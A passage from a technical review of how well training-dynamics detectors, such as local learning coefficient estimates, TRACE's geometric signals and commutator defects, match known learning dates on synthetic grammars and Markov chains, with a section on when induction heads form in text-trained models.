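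The procedure can fail in several ways. If the gradient term is too large, the estimates explode. If η is too small, the chains don't move far enough within 200 steps. If γ is too small, a chain may escape to better weights, which lowers the average loss and can make the estimate negative. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier, so the researchers also checked them on earlier checkpoints.

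A large γ avoids escapes but introduces a bias. In a direction with curvature h, where the loss is hw²/2, the estimator gives

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in one place and 200 in another. With γ = 100, the estimate is about 0.15 for w² and 0.49 for 100w². The true LLC ignores curvature, but the estimate therefore does not, and a change in the estimated LLC can partly reflect a change in curvature.

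The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a half-trained network is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates anyway, but they describe the reason as an open problem. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, don't guarantee that estimated values are accurate for transformers, but they expect the estimates to show correctly which of two heads has the higher LLC.

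### From an LLC curve to stages

Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve, calculate its slope with respect to ln t, and place a stage boundary wherever the slope is zero. If the curve levels off during a rise or fall without the slope reaching zero, they accept a point where the slope is smallest in magnitude, provided it is below a threshold. The procedure is automatic once the researchers have chosen the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the threshold, but the result depends on those choices.

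The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. With n data points, the cost of a region of weights is approximately

n · loss + LLC · ln n

and the region with the lowest cost gets the most probability. Suppose one solution has an LLC of 5, and another has an LLC of 20 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 nats. The simpler solution wins until about 14,000 data points, when 0.01n overtakes 15 ln n. As the data grow, the most probable weights jump to more accurate and more complex solutions. Gradient descent doesn't sample weights in this way, so Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. The example also describes only increases in the LLC, whereas some of their stages have a falling LLC.

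The language model's five stages had these boundaries:

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The network learned bigram frequencies |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, while the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
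| 5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

Wang and colleagues call the fifth stage convergence. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds, but in three runs the procedure divided the fifth into further stages. LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from these extra boundaries.

Specific measurements support the first two stages. At the first boundary, the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the bigram frequencies reached its minimum, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Removing positional information had almost no effect on the loss until after that boundary. The researchers compared the loss on the final tokens of common sequences with the loss at the same positions in ordinary text, so general improvement alone would not affect the score.

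The induction circuit is harder to assign to a single stage because its formation crosses LLC boundaries. The weights of the relevant heads in the two layers began to align during stage 2, before their attention patterns changed. The previous-token scores then rose through stages 3 and 4. Dating the circuit by weight alignment would therefore place it in an earlier stage than dating it by attention.

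Hoogland and colleagues also use "stage" for a period of change, with boundaries at the pauses between changes. At the first boundary, the network had just come closest to the bigram predictor. A behavioural date falls partway through a change, so even a perfect LLC detector would mark one boundary before it and one after it. A fair comparison of boundaries with behavioural dates has to allow for the length of the transition.

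### A test on linear regression

Hoogland and colleagues also applied the method to an artificial source. Each sequence contains pairs of an input vector x and a number y, where y is t·x plus noise. The hidden vector t is random and differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs. Without context, the best prediction is zero, because t is zero on average.

The five stages had boundaries at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps. The network learned to predict roughly zero in the first stage and to use the context in the second. In the third and fourth, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalisation layer also fell to zero, which may partly explain why the LLC decreased over these stages. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth. The stages were similar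 across all five seeds.

The first two boundaries in this run are clearly visible in the loss, so a slope detector might have found them with much less computation. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues showed only the third of the four boundaries. They began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again at about step 120,000, close to that boundary. Hoogland and colleagues count the other three as failures of the Hessian. That is fair for the two that appear in the loss, but the fourth depends mainly on the LLC itself, so it is weaker evidence that the Hessian missed something real.

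### Single heads and selected data

One LLC for the whole network can't show which part changed. Wang and colleagues therefore introduce *refined* LLCs for the same kind of two-layer language model. The weight-refined version varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined version calculates the loss on a chosen type of data. Researchers can combine the two.

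Wang and colleagues plotted the weight-refined LLC of every head throughout training. The curves were similar at first and then separated. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape alone produced the same groups as an independent classification of the heads by function: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and *multigram* heads, which memorise common combinations of tokens, with or without gaps. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, tended to end with lower values than heads that had memorised more combinations.

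Two induction heads had almost identical overall LLCs at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher LLC when the researchers used computer code as the data. They then removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose predictions suffered most. The head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. The LLC on code had therefore correctly predicted a difference between the heads that the overall LLC didn't show.

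Wang and colleagues also generated data with a one-layer transformer, which limited the data to combinations that such a network can predict. From about stage 3, the heads' LLCs on these data began to fall below those on ordinary text. The LLCs of multigram heads in the first layer began to fall, while those in the second layer rose. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers work together on more complex combinations. For a synthetic source, researchers could similarly generate data from a reference predictor, which might show when each head starts to learn structure that the predictor doesn't capture.

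The refined versions lose some of the LLC's usefulness as a detector because researchers have to choose the components and the data. Changing the data also adds a technical problem. Weights at a minimum of the loss on all text may not be at a minimum of the loss on code, so the sampling chains are more likely to find nearby weights with lower loss.

### Patterns too weak to register

A synthetic skill that occurs in only a few sequences might be too weak to affect the LLC. Chen and Murfet (2025) study a closely related question in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They put the probability of each continuation after each context into a matrix, weight the contexts by frequency, and use a singular value decomposition to split the matrix into patterns called *modes*. A mode's singular value measures its strength. If a context x is always followed by y, and y never follows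 anything else, the pair forms its own mode, with a singular value equal to the square root of the probability of x. The singular value is 0.1 for a pair with a probability of 1%, and 0.001 for a pair with a probability of one in a million.

In real text, many contexts often share a mode. One of the stronger modes Chen and Murfet found in a large text collection predicts "to" after contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected".

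The two-state chain that stays in state 0 with probability 0.9 and in state 1 with probability 0.6 has two modes, with singular values of 0.84 and 0.24. Dropping the weaker mode and rescaling the rest into valid probabilities gives the same prediction after either state, 0.84 for state 0 and 0.16 for state 1, which is close to the token frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2. Removing a weak mode can thus turn the full source into something like a simpler reference predictor. This example uses the simpler of the paper's two truncation rules. The other, which the theory relies on, uses the closest valid distribution made only from the retained modes, but no such distribution exists for this chain.

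Chen and Murfet prove that the estimated LLC barely changes when one removes weak modes from the data, as long as the network's loss and gradients barely change either. With a constant step size, the bound on the difference is approximately

nβQA / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB

where A limits the change in the gradient, B limits the change in the loss, Q limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and M limits the curvature. For experiments on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. If Q is 10, M is 20, and A and B are both 0.001, the bound is 0.03. Repeated LLC estimates for the linear-regression model had a standard deviation of 4.2, so a difference of 0.03 would be impossible to see there.

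The theorem requires M to be below γ/nβ, which is 30 with these settings. Chen and Murfet found no published curvature estimates for large transformers, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a small image network was 150. The condition also strongly biases the estimate, because if nβh is smaller than γ in every direction, each quadratic direction contributes less than 1/4 instead of 1/2. The theorem therefore covers only settings in which γ influences the samples more than the loss does. Chen and Murfet report no experiments in which they remove a mode and measure the LLC again.

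The formula for the bias suggests a more direct reason to worry about rare skills. Suppose a weight matters only for one skill, and the loss on the relevant tokens has a curvature of 100 in that weight. If all tokens involve the skill, the weight adds 0.38 to the estimate with the Pythia settings. If only one token in 10,000 involves it, the curvature of the average loss is 0.01, and the weight adds less than 0.0002. In both cases, the weight would add 1/2 to the true LLC. A circuit with thousands of such weights would still add less than 1 to the estimate.

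Chen and Murfet describe β as controlling the resolution of the measurement. A higher β makes the samples more sensitive to small differences in loss, so the estimate includes rarer patterns. At the same γ, nβ would have to rise from 10 to 30,000 for the weight in the example to contribute 1/4. Sampling at such a high β would require much smaller steps and longer chains. Partly for this reason, Hoogland and colleagues chose a lower β than the theory recommends.

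Chen and Murfet also suggest why LLC estimates work on half-trained networks. A network that has learned only the strong modes isn't at a minimum of the full loss, but it may be near a minimum of the loss on data without the weak modes. If the estimator can't distinguish the two losses, it effectively measures the LLC at that second minimum. In that case, the estimator is stable during training because it is insensitive to weak patterns.

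A data-refined LLC would avoid the problem of rarity, because a skill that affects one token in 10,000 can affect most tokens in a suitable subset. But researchers would have to know about the skill already to choose that subset.

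## Detector boundaries compared with known learning dates

Researchers who know the grammar or Markov chain that generated a network's training data can use that knowledge to check a detector. They establish what the network learned and when, run the detector on the same checkpoints, and count how many of its boundaries match the known dates.

### Scoring a detector

A fair comparison has four steps:

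1. Fix the known dates. The researchers choose a dating rule, such as the crossing of two KL curves, and write down the dates before anyone runs the detector.
2. Run the detector blind. Whoever chooses its smoothing, thresholds and time axis hasn't seen the known dates and tunes these settings only on other runs.
3. Match boundaries to dates. A boundary matches a date if the two differ by no more than a set factor, which is a fixed distance in logarithmic time. Each date can match only one boundary, and each boundary only one date.
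4. Count the hits, the misses (dates without a boundary) and the false alarms (boundaries without a date), and record how early or late each hit is.

In an invented example, a network learns one thing at step 1,000 and another at step 8,000. The detector reports boundaries at steps 900, 3,000 and 8,500. With a tolerance of a factor of 1.25, a boundary counts only if it falls between steps 800 and 1,250 or between steps 6,400 and 10,000.

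| Reported boundary | Nearest known date | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | Early by a factor of 1.11 | Hit |
| 3,000 | 8,000 | Early by a factor of 2.67 | False alarm |
| 8,500 | 8,000 | Late by a factor of 1.06 | Hit |

The detector has two hits, one false alarm and no misses. The false alarm matters because a detector that reports enough boundaries will hit every date by luck. Three steps picked at random between 100 and 100,000, uniformly on a log scale, would hit both dates about 2% of the time, and thirty would do so about 75% of the time.

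The tolerance must be larger than the gaps between checkpoints but small enough to distinguish neighbouring dates. It can't correct for a poorly chosen known date. For example, induction heads seem to form about three times later when researchers date them by recall accuracy instead of prefix matching.

For detectors that mark pauses between changes, as Hoogland and colleagues' LLC method does, the known dates should be the start and end of each change. Suppose the change at step 8,000 in the example begins at 6,000 and ends at 11,000. A perfect detector of this kind would report 6,000 and 11,000, but the rule above would count one miss and two false alarms.

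### TRACE's test on semantic frames

Aljaafari and colleagues test TRACE on a synthetic corpus of 25,000 sentences. Their generator picks an event frame, such as a transfer with an agent, an action and a theme, and fills it with invented words, as in "noun2 verb3 noun5". It also records each word's part of speech and semantic role. The vocabulary has 9,000 words, of which a few are common and most are rare, as in natural language.

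The researchers trained three networks for 500 epochs each, or about 78,000 steps if every training sequence is one sentence. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and averaged the results over at least five seeds. During training, the curvature score fell, while the intrinsic dimension rose and then levelled off. They place the transition where the two curves cross.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Where the curves cross |
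|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 110,000 | After step 30,000 |
| Medium | 2 | 339,000 | No step given |
| Large | 3 | 749,000 | Around step 5,000 |

The curves also crossed in networks without feed-forward layers and in those with a single attention head. However, where they cross is partly arbitrary because curvature and dimension have different units. Measuring the loss in bits instead of nats would multiply the curvature score by 1.44 and leave the dimension unchanged. If the score falls in inverse proportion to the training step and the dimension is constant, the change of units alone would move a crossing from step 5,000 to step 7,200, which exceeds a tolerance of 1.25.

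Aljaafari and colleagues compare the crossing with two measures of linguistic knowledge. The first, the network's accuracy at predicting words of the right category, rose quickly and levelled off early. The second is the average confidence of probes for parts of speech and semantic roles. In the large network, this confidence dipped in the middle layer around the crossing while it rose in the last layer. The researchers describe this as a hand-off between layers.

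The probes probably can't date this change reliably. According to the appendix, their training data came from "an already trained model", and the main text is vaguer but seems to mean the same. If so, the researchers fitted each probe once, at the end of training, and applied it to earlier checkpoints. If a network separates agents from patients along one direction at step 5,000 and along a different direction at the end, a probe fitted at the end would miss the earlier distinction, which a new probe fitted at step 5,000 would detect. The method therefore tends to date knowledge too late, and a dip in confidence could mean only that the vectors have rotated. Parley avoids this problem by fitting new probes at each checkpoint.

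Confidence is also a weak measure because its formula averages the probe's output without checking whether the answer is right. This matters in the published scores for the finished large network, where the first-layer agent probe finds every example that contains an agent, with a precision of 95.9%. But the counts suggest that 95.9% of all examples contain an agent, so a probe that always answered yes would do equally well. Always answering yes for patients would give a precision of 54%. The patient probe reaches 58% in the first layer and 65% in the second, so it does find some information there.

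The comparison wasn't blind either. Aljaafari and colleagues also tracked mutual information, which measures how much the internal vectors reveal about the input, but excluded it from their main results because it was noisy and didn't consistently agree with the other signals. That is a sensible reason to stop using a detector, but a fair test would still count its errors, because removing a signal that disagreed makes agreement among the rest less surprising.

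TRACE's corpus shows what a network can learn, but it doesn't include the reference losses needed to tell when the network learns it. These losses would be hard to calculate because the generator keeps adjusting its word probabilities to balance easy and difficult positions, so the probability of a word depends on the sentences generated before it. The experiment shows that geometry and linguistic measures both change during training, but it doesn't provide enough learning dates to count a detector's hits and misses.

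### A curvature signal on nested parentheses

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, provides a case where detector dates can be compared with a known learning date. The task uses strings of 24 balanced parentheses, which form a simple context-free language. A two-layer transformer labels each position with its nesting depth, so the correct labels for "(()())" are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. It trains on only 50 strings, memorises them, and learns the general rule later. Xu dates this learning to the step at which accuracy on unseen strings reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row.

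The detector measures whether the order of two training steps matters. From the same weights θ, Xu updates the network on batch A and then batch B, and separately on B and then A. If the loss has no curvature, both orders lead to the same weights. The *commutator defect* is the distance between the two results, adjusted for the size of the steps:

D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|η g_A| |η g_B|)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches and η is the step size. The boundary is the first step at which D exceeds 20 and is more than ten times its early value.

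This boundary came before the known date in all 15 runs that learned the rule. With a tolerance of 1.25, only one run is a hit, with a boundary at step 1,000 and a known date at step 1,200. The other 14 each have one miss and one false alarm. In the median run, the known date was about 13 times as late as the boundary.

This scoring is harsh on the method, since Xu presents it as an early warning. But the boundary hardly indicates how long a run will take to learn the rule, which makes the warning much less useful. At a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs had a boundary at step 200, but they learned the rule at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest boundary learned the rule last.

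Xu reports that the lead time is proportional to the known date raised to the power 1.13, with an R² of 0.91. This fit is less informative than it looks, because the lead time is the known date minus the boundary. If every run had a boundary at step 500, the lead time would still follow the known date almost perfectly, with an exponent slightly above 1. Comparing the logarithms of the boundaries and the known dates directly gives an R² of only about 0.46 for the 15 runs.

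The defect can also rise without a change in curvature. Its numerator is proportional to the size of the gradients and its denominator to their square, so at constant curvature, gradients ten times smaller make the defect ten times larger. The gradients shrink as the network memorises its 50 strings. With cross-entropy, the curvature usually shrinks too, which limits the effect, but some of the early boundaries may still mark memorisation.

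One run shows why researchers should choose the rule for dating learning in advance. At the highest learning rate, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, exactly where the detector placed its boundary, but it kept dipping below 98% until step 11,900. The detector was exactly right if learning is dated from the first crossing, but early by a factor of 13 if it is dated from when accuracy stayed above 98%.

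Xu also tested whether the directions behind the defect affect learning. Pushing the weights along a direction of high defect reduced the number of steps needed to learn the rule from about 2,900 to 1,500. Removing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of training increased it to about 4,500. These results suggest that the geometry is relevant to learning the rule, although the onset of the defect is a poor estimate of when the model learns it.

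A second geometric signal is the share of variance in the path of the weights that the first principal component explains. In one run on the parentheses task, this share peaked at step 600 and then fell, well before the network learned the rule at step 2,900. On a different task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the share kept rising after the network had generalised. A detector based on the fall would be early on the parentheses task and late on the command task.

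### Two studies of changing geometry

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* uses a grammar well suited to testing detectors, though it doesn't run one. Every sentence contains a word from each of the categories M, N, P and Q, in that order. Q has 40 words in two groups of 20, and each group has two subgroups of 10. The P word determines which subgroup the Q word comes from. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 40 Q words has a loss of ln 40 = 3.69 nats at that position. The loss falls to 3.00 nats if the network spreads its probability over only the correct group, and to 2.30 if it does so over only the correct subgroup.

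The study used 150 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and its dates for the broad, middle and narrow categories (steps 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000) are far enough apart for a tolerance of 1.25. The order also seems reliable, since in 100 further networks the probability given to the right broad category rose first, followed by those for the middle and narrow categories. The same happened in ten networks for each of six versions of the grammar with the categories in different orders.

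The exact dates are less certain because the researchers read them by eye from two-dimensional plots of one network's word embeddings. In one example, the 40 words a network rated most likely at step 15,000 were already exactly the 40 Q words. This suggests that predictions can change well before the plots show it, though the example may come from a different run. Dating each change by its reference losses would be better. The network would also limit the choice of detector, because its vectors have only four entries and its intrinsic dimension can't change much.

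One of the synthetic languages in *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels such as "red circle". Each input also contains a unique identification number, so no input ever occurs with two different labels. The network's internal vectors at first group inputs by shared colour or shape, even though the network could treat the labels as unrelated. Later this grouping fades, and the vectors for different labels become almost equally far apart.

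To follow these changes, the researchers measure the similarity between every pair of inputs and compare the results with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity is the number of shared attributes, so a red circle has a similarity of 2 to another red circle, 1 to a red square and 0 to a blue star. In the label pattern, similarity is 1 for inputs with the same label and 0 otherwise. The correlation with the semantic pattern rose early, in some networks almost to 1, and then fell. The correlation with the label pattern kept rising, especially in larger networks.

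The fall is easy to underestimate because the label and semantic patterns have a correlation of 0.71 with each other. Even a network that matched the label pattern perfectly would correlate that strongly with the semantic one. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis without same-label pairs, and still find the semantic grouping early in training.

They find a similar rise and fall in a language with a fixed word order and in a hierarchical grammar, where a word's position in the parse tree determines which earlier word sets its category. In the hierarchical grammar, the grouping appeared later and was still faintly visible after 10,000 passes through the data. It remained stronger in narrow networks than in wide ones.

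A geometric detector might report one boundary when the grouping appears and another when it fades. If the network already fits the training labels, the fading probably has little effect on its predictions. The second boundary would then look like a false alarm when compared with a list of dates when behaviour changed, even though the geometry did change. These networks also train on the same data many times, so it is unclear whether the grouping would fade in the same way with fresh data at every step.

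### The missing LLC test

A limited search of preprints found no study that estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC) at checkpoints of a network trained on Markov chains or a probabilistic context-free grammar. The closest LLC test is Hoogland and colleagues' experiment on linear regression, which also uses an artificial source but has few independent learning dates to check the LLC against. Xu's experiment is the closest test of other geometric detectors, but its task, labelling depth, requires little more than counting parentheses.

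Parley's grammar would be a good place to start because the levels of its loss plateaus have already been calculated. The published probes are too far apart for this purpose. Saving a checkpoint each time the step count grows by 10% would produce about 80 checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,097,152. That number is manageable, but estimating the LLC at every checkpoint could still take a lot of compute. TRACE's geometric and probing measurements, which don't include the LLC, increased the training time of its large network from about 34 to 139 minutes.

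### Boundaries without a known counterpart

In the invented example, the boundary at step 3,000 could be a false alarm, or it could mark a skill missing from the list of known dates. With a known source, researchers can compare the network's predictions just before and after the boundary for every kind of context. On a two-state Markov chain, for instance, this comparison could show that the network had learned what follows one state but not the other.

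A boundary may mark preparation for a later step even if the network's predictions haven't changed. The first layer of Edelman and colleagues' networks, for example, began to favour odd distances before the second drop in loss. Researchers should therefore compare a detector's boundaries with two separate lists, one of the dates when behaviour changed and one of the dates when circuits changed. A change that affects neither behaviour nor circuits could be rearranging the weights without altering what the network computes.

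Repeating the run with other seeds helps remove random boundaries, but it can't remove those caused by a shared training schedule. In TRACE, for instance, the learning rate warms up over the first 1,000 steps of every run, so the end of the warm-up could produce a boundary at step 1,000 in all of them. Changing the warm-up length would test this.

A better test is to change the source so that the suspected skill is no longer useful. If the boundary disappears while the others stay in place, researchers have good reason to add the skill to the list. The boundary should still count as a false alarm in the original run, and the longer list should apply only to new runs. Otherwise researchers could excuse almost any false alarm by finding something that changed around the same time.

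### Runs without steps

Negative controls are runs in which a detector should find fewer boundaries or none. The simplest would use tokens drawn uniformly at random. The best possible loss is then that of uniform guessing, so the network has nothing to learn from the data. Its weights will still move because each batch is different. Any boundary the detector reports after the network has settled at that loss is a false alarm.

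Edelman and colleagues found that one-layer networks never make the second transition on random Markov chains, which makes them a useful control for the induction head. A detector that reports this transition in both one-layer and two-layer networks is probably responding to something else, such as the training schedule.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta provide two ways to test the number of boundaries a detector finds. The first compares their two-step dense grammar with their one-step sparse grammar. The second keeps the grammar dense but shortens its sentences from four tokens to two. The loss then falls in a single step because there is only one level of rules to learn. They used a smaller network for the two-token sentences, so a proper control would need new runs with the same network for both lengths. A detector that marks the start and end of a change should still find both ends of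 the single fall.

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic and included, as controls, two operations on which they never generalised. The commutator defect still grew by a factor of 30 to 50 in these runs. That is well above the tenfold rise that the boundary rule requires, although the rule also requires the defect to exceed 20. Xu concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient.

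TRACE has a control for its probes, which performed at or near chance on untrained networks, but none for the crossing of the curvature and dimension curves. One option would be to train the same networks on shuffled sentences, which would remove most of the syntax but keep the word frequencies. If the curves still crossed at about the same step, the crossing would be poor evidence that a network had learned semantic roles.

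A few clean controls can't show that false alarms are rare. If a detector reports nothing in 20 control runs, it could still raise false alarms in as many as 14% of such runs (at 95% confidence). Controls also need to match the main runs in length and checkpoints, because a longer run gives a detector more opportunities to report a boundary.

### Loss and LLC are not independent evidence

When a boundary appears in both the loss and the LLC, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the LLC estimate includes the checkpoint's own loss. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings for their language model, a fall of 0.08 nats in that loss raises the estimate by about 1.8 if the average loss at the surrounding weights stays the same. In practice both usually change, but a drop in the checkpoint's loss can easily affect the LLC curve at the same step.

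Suppose two detectors each have a 10% chance of reporting a false boundary in a given window. Both would report one 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if their errors always occurred together, in which case the second detector would not help rule out false boundaries. Control runs can show which case is closer. The same caution applies to TRACE's curvature score, which also comes from the loss, and less directly to its intrinsic dimension.

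The known dates can also come from the same measurement the detector uses. If researchers date a stage by a plateau in the loss and then test a detector that looks for such plateaus, a high score is almost guaranteed. KL divergences are a better basis for the dates, but they still depend on the same predictions as the loss. Dates from attention scores or from swapping internal vectors are more independent and allow a fairer comparison between loss-based and geometric detectors.

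The LLC takes more computation than a simple slope detector, so it is worth using only if it finds known learning dates that the slope detector misses when both have the same false-alarm rate. A difference is most likely for circuits that form while the loss is nearly flat.

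## Synthetic sequences mixed into text

The networks whose learning stages can be calculated were trained only on synthetic sequences. Text gives a network many other things to learn, and repetition in text can also produce some of the same circuits. Timing measured on synthetic sequences alone may therefore not hold when text is mixed in. Induction heads are the best test case because researchers have measured when they form both in networks trained on Markov chains and in networks trained on text.

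### When induction heads form on text

In training steps, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to models trained on text is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C the context size, as before. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. (The earlier figure of 2,900 steps comes from the unrounded exponents.) Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, but it increases the number of tokens by 55%.

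The formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.986 with the observed token counts. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 28 of their 35 models and predicted the other seven, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on the split. However, all the models they trained themselves had the same peak learning rate, so the formula can't show how the learning rate affects when the heads form. It may also fail for very long contexts. In runs with 128 sequences per step, the heads seemed to form later, not earlier, at the largest context sizes. They suspect that finding the right earlier token becomes harder in a long context, but they haven't tested this.

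The formula doesn't seem to carry over to Markov chains. For Edelman and colleagues' batches of 64 sequences with 100 tokens each, it gives about 7,100 steps. But in one of their two-state runs, the odd–even attention pattern that comes shortly before the second drop in loss was already visible at step 1,000. The induction head therefore probably formed several times sooner than it would have on text. Their networks also had a far smaller vocabulary and narrower vectors, so the use of Markov chains instead of text may not be the only reason.

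Synthetic sequences can also help show when a circuit forms during training on text, even if they are not in the training data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a 14-million-parameter model on the Pile, a large text collection, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested each one on sequences whose second half repeats the first. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the repeated tokens began to influence each other strongly, as measured by how their losses vary together when the weights change. If the run used the usual batches for this model family, Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the onset near step 390, so checkpoints 100 steps apart would date it only to within about 25%.

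### How much repetition is enough

Longer contexts give more tokens per step, but they also contain more repeated bigrams. To separate the two effects, Aoyama and colleagues selected chunks of text so that a chosen share contained a repeated bigram. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and reach a higher final value. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated bigram, no induction heads formed.

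More repetition tended to go with earlier onset, but the correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). These values correspond to only about seven configurations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

To control repetition more precisely, they defined two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens in a sequence that have occurred before. *Reliability* is the number of repeated bigrams divided by the number of repeated tokens. Take the ten words

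the cat saw the dog and the cat ran off

Three of them are repeats (two of "the" and one of "cat"), so the frequency is 0.3. Only one bigram, "the cat", occurs again, so the reliability is 1/3.

They then measured which tokens follow which in web text, sampled 64-token sequences from these bigram statistics, and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They trained one model for each of 60 combinations of the two values. With a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. With a reliability of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.1, they did form, although the number of repeated bigrams was the same. A head that copies the previous successor is of little use if the copied token is usually wrong, even when there are many chances to copy.

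The researchers fitted a boundary to these results:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

On the boundary, the best head's predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. The transition is gradual, so some heads also form slightly below the boundary.

Induction heads form on the text that supplied the bigram statistics, with 64-token contexts, even though that text falls short of this boundary. In 64-token sequences of the text, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The sampled sequences contain repeats only in their second half, so a fair comparison requires doubling the text's frequency to about 0.35. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.23, more than three times the text's actual value.

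A likely reason is that repetition in text is uneven. The standard deviation of reliability between sequences is 0.09, larger than its mean, so some passages contain far more repetition than average. The sampling procedure applies the same rates at every position, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this is a realistic model of language. Knowing a text's average repetition rates is therefore not enough to predict from synthetic runs whether it will produce induction heads.

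### Nine constructed Markov sources

Aoyama and colleagues also constructed Markov sources with 10,000 tokens to find out which other properties matter. In a source with *local dependency*, the distribution of the next token depends on the current token. In a source with *categories*, tokens fall into groups with similar successors. The overall token frequencies were uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, as in natural language, a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Without local dependency, all tokens have the same successors and can't form separate categories, which leaves nine possible combinations of the three properties.

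| Imposed frequency and reliability | Sources with induction heads, by prefix matching |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the Zipfian source with local dependency and categories |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All six sources with local dependency |

By this measure, local dependency is necessary, and token frequencies and categories matter only near the boundary. But the other measures give a different result, since the repetitive runs that had high recall despite low prefix-matching scores used sources without local dependency. The imposed repetition also makes the tokens in these sequences depend on each other, even though the underlying chain generates them independently.

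The sources without local dependency are also much harder to predict. Before the researchers impose any repetition, these sources have an entropy of 6.6 to 9.2 nats per token, compared with 4.3 to 4.5 for the others. This difference could explain part of the apparent effect of local dependency. Making the token frequencies more skewed would lower the entropy without adding dependency, which would help separate the two explanations.

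Aoyama and colleagues checked only whether induction heads were present at the end of training, so neither the 60 models nor the nine sources show when the heads form. They expect that the smaller vocabulary changed when the heads formed.

### Adding repetitive sequences during training

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the timing more directly by changing the text during the period when induction heads form. They used models with 14 to 160 million parameters from the Pythia family. To choose which samples to change, they estimated the influence of each training sample z on a measurement f of one head's behaviour:

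I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L is the training loss, H is its Hessian, and the gradients cover only that head's weights. Counting a sample z more heavily in the loss shifts these weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and the product of this shift with ∇f estimates how much the head changes, as measured by f.

They then repeated the training with no more than 10% of the samples changed. Removing the most influential samples delayed the induction heads, while duplicating those samples made the heads form faster. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless repeated strings.

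The researchers also used a language model to find patterns in these samples and write programs that generate similar sequences. Adding these sequences sped up the formation of induction heads in models of several sizes. This comes close to introducing a synthetic source at a chosen step, although nobody has calculated reference losses for the sequences.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding about onset. If a score starts to rise at the same step but climbs faster, the three-line dating rule gives the same date, while a threshold rule gives an earlier one.

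The induction heads ended training with similar scores whether Chen and colleagues removed or duplicated samples. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples, the induction score still rose noticeably. Networks therefore form induction heads from ordinary text without any particular set of samples, and added repetition mainly changes how soon the heads form. So if a network trained on text mixed with a synthetic source develops an induction head, that isn't evidence that it learned the head from the synthetic source.

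### Copy snippets throughout training

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether extra practice at copying makes a model better at learning from context. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts short snippets between text sequences from the Pile. Each snippet is 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens again, in the original order or reversed. The probability of inserting a snippet before each text sequence falls linearly from 50% to zero over the course of training. Sabry and Belz compared forward copies, backward copies, a mixture of both, and text alone in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps.

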